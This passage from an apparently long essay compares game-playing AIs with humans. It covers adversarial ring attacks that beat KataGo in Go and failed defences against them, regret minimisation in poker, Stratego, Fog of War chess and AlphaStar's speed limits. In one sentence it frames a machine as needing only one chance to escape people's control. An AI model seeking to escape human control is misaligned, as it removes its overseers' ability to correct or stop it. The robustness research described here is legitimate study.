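As with Stockfish in a fortress, searching further ahead helps less than one might expect, because the capture can still lie beyond the search. Adversaries can also learn to set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary that faced far less search.

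The mistake is specific to rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set up a small board with a ring on it and Black winning. A Go program they had trained gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program's estimate fell to 2%. White's real chance was about that low in both positions.

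Wu suspected that KataGo's network had learnt to judge a group's safety locally, from each stone's surroundings. This method might work for a chain with loose ends but fail for one that forms a ring, perhaps because it counts some liberties twice. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research, notes that such rings are also rare in human games. If they were rare in self-play too, KataGo had little opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

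The attack needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. This is some evidence that a bigger game leaves more room for undiscovered mistakes, but the adversary had also practised much less on small boards.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary plays poorly against anyone except a Go program. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The public could play it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about beginner level. Its results may have suffered slightly because it chose its moves as if its human opponents would reply like KataGo.

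KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The spinning-top picture makes such a cycle near the top of the game unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The weakness is also very large. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits would be rated about 5,120 on the scale used for professionals, roughly 1,250 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Winning 97% of games against it would normally take a rating about 600 points higher still. The attack would therefore have to add about 1,850 Elo points to the strength of the best human player ever to produce the adversary's results, and the adversary is much weaker than that player. Ratings this far above human level are rough, but no reasonable correction would remove the gap.

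Pelrine learnt the attack by studying the adversary's games, and then used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest KataGo bot, which the researchers had no connection with. He also won games in which he gave the bot three, five and nine extra stones. A professional given nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine on how hard the method is to learn: "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult."

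The attack works on other programs too. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other people have beaten FineArt and ELF OpenGo with it. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It kept playing as if its opponents would reply like KataGo, while Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to each opponent.

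*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these results, argues that no Go program is truly superhuman if strong human players can beat the best ones. Whether that is right depends on which humans are meant. KataGo's lead over people who don't know the attack is as large as before, but a person who knows it can beat an undefended version most of the time. This vulnerability matters more in a contest where the opponent may use any weakness.

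### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. He selected positions from the adversary's games by hand, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

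Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of the same training would protect KataGo from new attacks. Newly trained adversaries still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. They also won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, although Wu had by then added positions from some of the newer attacks to KataGo's training.

Another adversary found a different weakness in the December version. KataGo would offer it two stones and then need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but far fewer when it searched much more.

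For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two other adversaries, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. The defended version was also somewhat worse at normal Go, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo from 2022.

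The third defence tested Wu's explanation. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

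| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| New program with a transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

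The 2024 figures show that an extra year of defensive training hadn't made KataGo safe. They are higher than the 2023 figures, but most of the rows involve different adversaries, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Training each KataGo adversary in the table took 9% to 26% as much computing power as training the version it attacked.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up, had suspected them but later withdrew the idea, suggesting instead that the newer attacks delay the collapse so that it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who judges groups differently. Both explanations could be true, since self-play could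 leave a program with a mistake that search is too shallow to correct.

People can also beat some of the defended versions. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt by building an unusually large ring, a strategy he copied from the adversary that had beaten the May 2024 version. He found another ring attack much harder, needing more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He never got the gift attack to work at 256 visits or above, probably because it requires very precise control over which parts of the board KataGo examines.

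In summer 2026, Wu released new KataGo networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring attacks. Judging by the earlier transformer's results, the new design alone probably hasn't removed the weakness. Further training since May 2024 may have reduced it, but how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them is still unknown.

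### Why nobody found it earlier

These attacks are the best evidence against the view that superior depth is enough. Stockfish's opponents can rarely set up a fortress, but KataGo's opponents could lead it into a ring in almost every game and win outright, even though Go has fixed rules and no hidden information.

However, a machine found this weakness, and it could query KataGo's network without limit, practise against weaker versions first, and train while KataGo stayed the same. According to TechSpot, the researchers had it play more than a million games. Many professionals and amateurs have used KataGo since Wu released it in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

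A person who played ten games a day would need about 270 years to play a million games, but a thousand people could do it in 100 days. The number of games needed therefore probably doesn't fully explain why people hadn't found the attack. Most people play KataGo to learn good moves, so they have little reason to try an attack that begins with bad ones.

People may also trust the machine too much to notice its mistakes. 羊城晚报's report on Shin's match observes that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, and tends to avoid a fight. That assumption is usually sensible but wrong in a ring attack, and players who make it will rarely test whether the group is safe.

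Shin had good reason to look for weaknesses. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won 250 million won, including his match fee, plus a car. His two wins were narrow, so they don't look like ring attacks, which usually end with a very large margin. He may have thought the attack too risky against the latest KataGo, or he may have wanted to win by playing good Go, so we can infer little from his choice about whether the attack would have worked.

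Another objection is that KataGo stayed the same throughout each match. Pelrine could win 14 games with the same idea because the bot learnt nothing from losing the first. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist one particular attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. A program that kept learning between games might therefore lose only once or twice to an opponent with a single trick.

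The nine rounds also show the limits of this argument, because KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after it had learnt to handle the old ones. A person who knows the attack can defend against almost every version in the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring in time. KataGo had seen many thousands of examples without learning anything as general. An opponent who can keep inventing variations may therefore stay ahead even of a program that learns, at least if the program learns the way KataGo did.

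### A test with unaided players

A better test of whether inventive opponents can find a blind spot would have people search for weaknesses without a machine's help. Ordinary matches, such as the 20 games of Stratego against Sokota and colleagues' program, are too short for such a search. Because Go players already know about rings, the organisers would have to count only new kinds of weakness or choose a game in which nobody has yet trained an adversary.

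Researchers could give one group of strong players a frozen copy of the program for several months, with prizes for any method that wins repeatedly. A second group could face a copy that trains on every game it loses, and a third could use an adversarial program or inspect the Go program's network. If only the third group succeeded, the program's superior depth would probably be enough against people on their own, but not against people with good tools. If the first group succeeded and the second didn't, the program's safety would depend on how quickly it could learn. If both succeeded, human inventiveness would be enough to overcome a very large lead.

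A few games would be enough to confirm a discovery. Against a program that normally wins 99.9% of its games, a player has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of winning two or more out of ten by luck. The organisers could then ask the player to teach others the method and see whether they could also win with it, as people did with Pelrine's attack.

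## Does hidden information shrink the lead? Poker, Stratego and chess in fog

A predictable program can lose repeatedly to the same attack, as KataGo did. Predictability is even more harmful in games with hidden information, because opponents also use a player's moves to work out what the player is hiding. A strong player therefore has to randomise, and programs for these games needed different methods from those that worked in chess and Go.

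### Why good players randomise

Kuhn poker is small enough to show this with simple arithmetic. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the rules. Two players each put a chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. They then take turns passing or betting one more chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot. Otherwise, the higher card wins it.

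Suppose the first player always bets with the 3 and never with the 1 or the 2. An opponent holding the 2 then knows that a bet means the 3, so the opponent folds and loses only one chip. If the first player also always bets with the 1, half the bets this opponent faces are bluffs. Calling then wins two chips as often as it loses two, which is better than losing one chip by folding.

The best plan lies between these extremes. If the first player bets with the 1 with probability b, an opponent who calls with the 2 gets an average of

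(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

Folding always loses one chip, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding when this expression equals −1. That happens at b = 1/3, when the player bluffs with the 1 a third of the time. The right way to play the 1 therefore depends on how the same player would have played the 3, a card the player doesn't have.

Even a perfect player will lose some games when information is hidden. A Fog of War chess player can't reasonably guard against every attack an unseen piece might be making, so a few unlikely attacks will succeed. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* points out that even a player who followed an exact equilibrium strategy would occasionally lose to someone who moved at random.

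### Learning from regret

Regret matching is a simple way for a program to find good mixtures of moves. In Neller and Lanctot's example, two people play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. The learner plays rock, the opponent plays paper, and the learner loses a dollar. The learner would have done one dollar better with paper, which draws, and two dollars better with scissors, which wins. These differences are the learner's regrets, and the learner chooses the next move at random with probabilities proportional to them.

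Suppose this produces scissors, and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have been one dollar better and paper two dollars better. The learner adds these amounts to the earlier regrets and works out new probabilities from the totals.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regrets from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
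| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An opponent who understood the method could do the same calculations, predict the program's probabilities and exploit them. The method works as preparation, when the program plays against a copy of itself. The two copies' probabilities vary widely from round to round, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot warn that people often wrongly expect the latest strategy, rather than the average, to be the good one.

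Counterfactual regret minimisation extends the idea to games with several decisions. It keeps a separate list of regrets for every situation that a player can distinguish, such as "I hold the 2 and my opponent has bet". Kuhn poker has 12 of these. In each situation, the regret for not having chosen action a is

r(a) = π × (v(a) − v)

Here v(a) is the average result of choosing a, v is the average result of the current strategy, and π is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this situation. The weight π leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the program keeps learning about situations it currently avoids.

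In Kuhn poker, a bluff emerges within two rounds. Both players start by passing or betting with equal probability in every situation. A first player with the 1 then loses 1.25 chips on average by passing but only 0.5 by betting, because the opponent folds half the time, even with the 3. Leaving out π, which is the same throughout, the regrets are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing, so in the second round the program always bluffs with the 1.

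The opponent has also learnt from the first round, and now calls every bet with the 2 or the 3. Each bluff loses two chips, while passing loses one. That adds a regret of 1 for passing and brings the totals to 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing. The program therefore bluffs 37.5% of the time in the third round. This is already close to one third, although the figure will swing many more times before the average settles.

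### Poker at full size

*OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper about a software library for games research, describes how this method transformed poker research. A version of it produced a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. That game has about 10^13 decision points, while the no-limit game has 10^161, too many for a program to go through even once.

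Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus dealt with this by first solving a simplified game that left out most bet sizes and grouped similar hands. For example, the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round were sorted into 1.25 million groups. Libratus played the simplified game against itself to produce a "blueprint", a detailed plan for the early betting and a rough one for the rest.

During a match, Libratus recalculated its plan for the later betting in full detail. Earlier programs did this by assuming the opponent would also follow the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead looked for a plan that made the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever hand the opponent held. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the blueprint's estimates of the opponent's prospects are wrong by at most Δ, the new plan's exploitability is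 at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable. As the professionals searched for weaknesses, Libratus also recorded bets that the blueprint had left out and improved its strategy by computing replies to the most useful ones.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists over 20 days. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the AI won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. That is about 17,600 big blinds in total. The win had a statistical significance of 99.98%.

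Two years later, the same researchers' Pluribus played the six-player game, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing on average. When it looked ahead, it considered four ways each opponent might continue: following the blueprint, or folding, calling or raising more often than the blueprint would. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13, and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was about half that, so the evidence that it was ahead is good but much weaker than for Libratus.

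Researchers now treat superhuman play at no-limit hold'em as an established result, and many have moved on to games that hide more.

### When there is too much to list

Libratus could reconsider a hand in detail because there are relatively few possible deals. One player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, which leaves 1,225 possible pairs for the other, or about 1.6 million combinations in all. In Stratego, each player can arrange their pieces in 10^33 ways at the start. A computer that checked a billion of these arrangements every second would need about 30 million billion years to check them all.

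A program can't ignore the less likely arrangements, because the opponent interprets each move by considering everything the player might be hiding. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the developers of the Stratego program Ataraxos, says that the methods developed for poker "definitely could not scale in this setting". DeepMind (2022) also cites the game's length as an obstacle. A Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves, and it is rarely obvious how much any one move contributed to the result.

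DeepMind's program, DeepNash, learnt by self-play and did almost no searching during games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games (84%) on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues, who developed Ataraxos, explain that this was less impressive than it looked because most strong players had left the site by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the top-ranked players who tried it beat it.

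Ataraxos has three neural networks. One arranges the 40 pieces and another chooses moves, and both learn from the results of self-play games. The third is then trained on the finished program's games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.

Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through the same strategies. A rock-paper-scissors program that always switched to the best reply to its latest strategy would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Counterfactual regret minimisation avoids this by averaging the strategies from all rounds. Ataraxos instead limits how far each update can change its strategy and pulls the strategy towards random play. The updates are large and the pull is strong early in training, and both weaken later. When the developers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable,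 stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones appearing more often. It tries each candidate move in these imagined positions and plays on for up to 40 moves, with its own network choosing for both sides. It then shifts some probability towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

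The search raises the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 on the developers' own scale, but the rating falls to 1733 if the search can depart without limit from the network's usual choices. The imagined opponent plays exactly like Ataraxos, so an unrestrained search finds moves that exploit Ataraxos's own habits and fail against anyone else. The adversary trained to beat KataGo had a similar problem against other Go programs.

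### Twenty games against the best Stratego player

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and 15 Dutch ones, and has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. In 2025 he played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could test an idea in one game and use it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

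Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. If they were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. Niemeijer's fee was $1,000 plus $100 for each win, so he had less reason to spend weeks looking for a flaw than Shin Jin-seo had before playing KataGo. He also had only 15 minutes per game plus three seconds a move, and people might do better with more time.

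In August 2025, visitors to the world championship played another 40 games against the program, which won 38 and lost 2. Players noticed that it put valuable pieces near the front and hid its flag in back corners, which people consider hard to defend. It rarely used some common bluffs but tried others that people think are far too risky. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponents so persistently that some thought it rude.

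Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos needed 160 million practice games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, so the lower cost reflects more efficient learning as well as a faster simulator.

The developers also trained a version for Barrage, a variant in which each side has 8 pieces instead of 40. They first tested it without search, in matches of 50 games. It beat Niemeijer 26–21 with 3 draws, and two other top players by wider margins. With search, it played Niemeijer again and won 31–14 with 5 draws. He had already played 50 games against the version without search, which arranged its pieces in the same way and had a similar style, but this experience didn't make up for the added search.

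### Chess in fog

In Fog of War chess, a player wins by capturing the king. Players aren't warned when they are in check, so they can lose to a piece they never saw.

Poker methods fail here for a less obvious reason than in Stratego. A computer can usually store all the positions that a player in fog has to consider, but the best move also depends on what the opponent considers possible, what the opponent thinks the player considers possible, and so on. *General search techniques* gives an example of two seemingly unrelated positions that are connected by nine steps of this reasoning. A poker-style search would have to include both positions before it could analyse either, and the full set of connected positions can reach 10^18.

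The paper's program, Obscuro, cuts this chain short. It drops a position if it can rule the position out, the opponent can tell that it can, and it can tell that the opponent can. This could cause mistakes in theory but seems to work well in practice. On each move, Obscuro picks a few hundred possible positions at random and builds a tree of continuations from them. It then alternates between extending the tree and using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation to find good mixtures of moves. It judges the positions at the ends of the tree with Stockfish's evaluation, which assumes that both players can see the whole board.

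Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com 16 games to 4. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, the usual speed for this variant.

More computing time helps Obscuro only a little. A version with 16 seconds per move scored 52.3% against one with 8 seconds, a gain of about 16 Elo points. At that rate, Obscuro would need 36 more doublings for its lead over the top human to match Stockfish's lead over Carlsen, and the gains from each doubling have tended to shrink.

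### Separating luck from skill

Converted with the Elo formula, the results look like this:

| Program and game | Opponents | Effective win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, Stratego | visitors to the 2023 world championship | 68% | 130 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | visitors to the 2025 world championship | 95% | 510 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 85% | 300 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage | Niemeijer | 67% | 120 |
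| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | players of varying strength | 97% | 600 |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | top-ranked player | 80% | 240 |

Each match had only 20 games, so the AIs' true leads are uncertain. Ataraxos's lead over Niemeijer in Stratego could plausibly be from 100 to 500 rating points, and Obscuro's lead over the top human in fog of war chess from 60 to 420. Both ranges are well below the gap of about 800 points between Stockfish and Carlsen.

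The champion's four wins against Obscuro owe something to skill as well as luck. If luck settled 40% of Fog of War games regardless of who was playing, even a perfect player would score only 80%. But Obscuro won 97% against weaker players, which suggests that pure luck settles at most about 6% of games. An unlucky guess probably matters more against the top player, who makes fewer mistakes that would let Obscuro recover.

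Poker shows how much these figures depend on what counts as one game. The significance of Libratus's result implies that its winnings varied by roughly 14 big blinds per hand, about a hundred times its average gain. If the total follows a bell curve, its chance of being ahead after n hands is as follows:

| Hands played | Libratus's chance of being ahead | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 28 |
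| 1,000 | 63% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 85% | 300 |
| 120,000 | 99.98% | about 1,480 |

Libratus's skill is the same in every row, but its lead depends on how many hands of poker count as one game. It has almost no lead over an evening of 100 hands. Over 10,000 hands, its lead is about as large as Ataraxos's over Niemeijer, and the full match was more one-sided than any game of chess between Stockfish and Carlsen.

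A series of games has the same effect. A program for the online strategy game Generals.io won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best human players, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a win rate of 74%. If the games are independent, a player with that win rate takes a 21-game series by winning at least 11, and the probability is

P = Σ C(21, k) × 0.74^k × 0.26^(21−k), for k from 11 to 21

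which comes to 99.1%. Stockfish's expected score in a single game against Carlsen at his peak is also about 99.1%, so the whole series is as one-sided as one game of chess between them.

| Win rate per game | Best of 5 | Best of 21 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 68% | 84% |
| 74% | 89% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 85% | 97% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures assume a constant win rate. If the human learns and the machine doesn't, a longer series could help the human, as it would against a Go program with an undiscovered weakness.

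The player who wins 74% of games still has about a one in four chance of losing a one-off contest, even if that player is clearly more skilled. A war also happens only once, but luck may still average out over its thousands of decisions unless a single event, such as a surprise attack, decides the outcome.

Repetition can also help the weaker side if it needs only one win. A player with a 26% chance of winning each attempt has a 78% chance of winning at least once in five. Being better on average therefore does little to protect a defender who can't survive a single defeat. The machine could be the attacker or the defender, since it might need only one chance to escape people's control, or people might need only one chance to shut it down.

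When both sides can recover from losses, the stronger player gains by splitting one large gamble into many small ones, because the difference in skill takes time to show. For the same reason, the weaker player would rather stake everything at once.

### How much of the difference is due to hidden information

Fog of War chess has the same board and pieces as ordinary chess, so it is the closest to a controlled comparison. The machine's lead is much smaller with the fog, but the programs aren't equally mature. Many developers have tested Stockfish over many years, while Obscuro is a research program that evaluates positions as if there were no fog. A better Fog of War program would presumably have a larger lead.

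Other differences make Obscuro's lead look too large. About 19,000 people were active in the variant on Chess.com in April 2025, far fewer than play ordinary chess, so its best player has probably had fewer strong opponents to learn from than Carlsen has. The match was also played at blitz speed, which favours machines in ordinary chess. The net effect of these differences is hard to estimate, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole gap of almost 600 points, so hidden information probably reduces the machine's lead in a single game.

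In Stratego, by contrast, the AI's lead was larger in the version that hides more. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer in the full game, which has 40 pieces a side, but 67% in Barrage, which has 8 and hides far less. This is probably because Barrage games are shorter and more precarious, so the stronger player has less time to recover from a bad guess. A game can therefore become more open in one respect and still give the better player more opportunities to use an advantage.

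Stratego also counts against one argument for expecting a small lead, which is that people are already close to the limit and chance accounts for the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about forecasting. Margins among the best human Stratego players are very small because everyone has to take risks, according to Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship. Yet Ataraxos won by a margin that nobody had achieved at that level. Close results among the best humans may therefore show only that they are similar in skill.

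Ataraxos could not adapt, but it beat an expert who could, which is fairly strong evidence that superior depth is enough. However, its play was also varied. Much of its strength came from being hard to read, and its arrangements were less predictable than its human opponents'. In games with hidden information, a player needs some variety just to avoid giving secrets away, so depth and breadth are harder to separate than in chess.

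Niemeijer also couldn't train a program to attack Ataraxos, as researchers did with KataGo, and Ataraxos's exploitability is unknown. Because it randomises its play, it should be harder to lead into the same trap repeatedly, but it may still misjudge some kinds of position that rarely came up in its self-play.

Hidden information did much more to delay the machines' lead than to shrink it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but Libratus didn't beat the poker specialists until 2017, and Niemeijer could still beat DeepNash at Stratego in 2023. He lost to Ataraxos in 2025, although it had cost about a five-hundredth as much to train as DeepNash.

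## Is the lead in real-time games one of strategy or of speed?

Like Stratego and Fog of War chess, real-time strategy games hide information, but they also keep going while a player thinks. A program can therefore win by choosing better plans or by carrying out ordinary plans faster and more accurately than a person can with a mouse.

### What a running clock adds

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, soldiers and research. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they have to send scouts to see what the opponent is building. Games can last up to an hour, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), and an early investment may not pay off for a long time. Players also have to direct many units at once, often in several places.

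Fast, exact control is valuable because a small advantage in a fight can grow into a large one. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battle, assumes that every surviving unit can always fire at an enemy. Suppose two armies of 50 units meet, and better control makes one side's units 20% more effective. That side destroys the other army and still has

50 × √(1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 20 units

It can then attack an undefended base. Someone who saw only the final result might credit the winner with a much better strategy.

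### AlphaStar and its league

DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how its neural network learnt to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

AlphaStar then improved by playing against other programs, but it still needed the human examples. A program that can already fight with ground troops usually does worse when it first builds aircraft, because using them well takes a long series of correct actions. If it learns only from wins and losses, it soon stops building aircraft. In a simplified test on one map, a version trained without human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for a version that used them fully.

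In ordinary self-play, a program practises only against its latest self and may forget how to beat earlier versions, because styles of play in StarCraft can beat each other in cycles. In the simplified test, self-play alone reached almost the same rating as training against a mixture of current and past opponents, 1,519 against 1,540. But its win rate against the past version it beat least often averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

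DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs with different goals. It trained "main agents" to beat everyone, "main exploiters" to find flaws in the current main agents by playing against them, and "league exploiters" to find strategies that beat the whole league. DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to practice partners who expose a friend's weaknesses instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

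Main agents played half their games against past members of the league, and met the most troublesome ones most often. If a main agent beats a given opponent with probability p, its chance of facing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − p)^k

where k controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With k = 2, an opponent that wins half its games against the agent comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth.

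Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the simplified test from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters searched for weaknesses much as the adversary that beat KataGo did, but AlphaStar faced them throughout its training. They could still miss weaknesses, as similar training did with KataGo even after nine rounds.

### The exhibition and the argument about speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were on the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races. TLO normally played another race, and Synced (2019) reports that he considered his Protoss play below professional level. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, so his losses are better evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

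DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, while MaNa averaged 390. But an average can hide bursts of speed in the few seconds that decide a battle. A program that fights for six seconds of every minute, acting at a rate of 1,000 actions a minute during the fighting and 200 the rest of the time, also averages 280. DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either of its human opponents. Many observers thought AlphaStar had won through speed and accuracy that no human could match. Korzekwa judged this explanation mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

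In January 2019, the StarCraft II professional MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do, instead of seeing all the visible parts at once. This brought AlphaStar's overall record against professionals to 10–1. The camera may not be why MaNa won, since the new version had trained for only seven days and he had had five weeks to think about his earlier losses.

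DeepMind argued that the earlier victories came from better decisions, because the camera version rated almost as highly as the original on the company's internal scale. This is weak evidence, because the internal ratings came from games between programs and the camera did not limit the bursts of fast, accurate control.

### What the speed limits changed

DeepMind set stricter conditions for the final version of AlphaStar, in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard. AlphaStar had to use an in-game camera view and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the action based on it. AlphaStar also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it might react late to a surprise.

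The limits on AlphaStar's speed seem to have made its strategy more varied. TLO, who advised DeepMind, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that the unrestricted version often relied on one type of unit and a single, perfectly executed attack. Vinyals and colleagues found that both much tighter limits and looser ones made AlphaStar weaker. They suggest that a faster program may spend its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning new strategies.

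A cap on the number of actions doesn't control for accuracy. People waste many of their clicks repeating the same command, while a program can make every action useful. AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public servers under secret accounts, and players identified some of them partway through the test. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that replays from these accounts showed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

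The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, leaving up to 180 people above it. Its strength varied by race, with a rating of 6,275 as Protoss and 5,835 as Zerg. By Blizzard's formula, a player with a 440-point lead would win about 78% of games.

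Scientific American reports that AlphaStar couldn't beat the best player in the world, and quotes the AI researcher Dave Churchill, who thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

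Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes how visitors to Blizzard's fan convention could play against AlphaStar days after DeepMind published these results. Serral, the 2018 world champion, lost four games out of five. He had no warm-up and wasn't using his own equipment, and two of the losses were very close. Another player in the same situation won seven games out of ten. In the game Serral won, AlphaStar kept building the same units even after his stronger army began to destroy them. The results suggest that AlphaStar could beat a champion who was unprepared for it, but that people could learn to beat it fairly quickly.

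### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. In April 2019, the program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. If the two teams were equally strong, OpenAI Five would still win both games a quarter of the time, so the result shows that it could compete with the best players but doesn't show that it was better than them.

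The version of Dota 2 that the program played was also much less open than the full game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and that items letting a player control several units at once were excluded. The program's heroes bought items in an order set by hand-written rules. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 5 million match-ups between teams of five, while 117 allow about 2 × 10^16.

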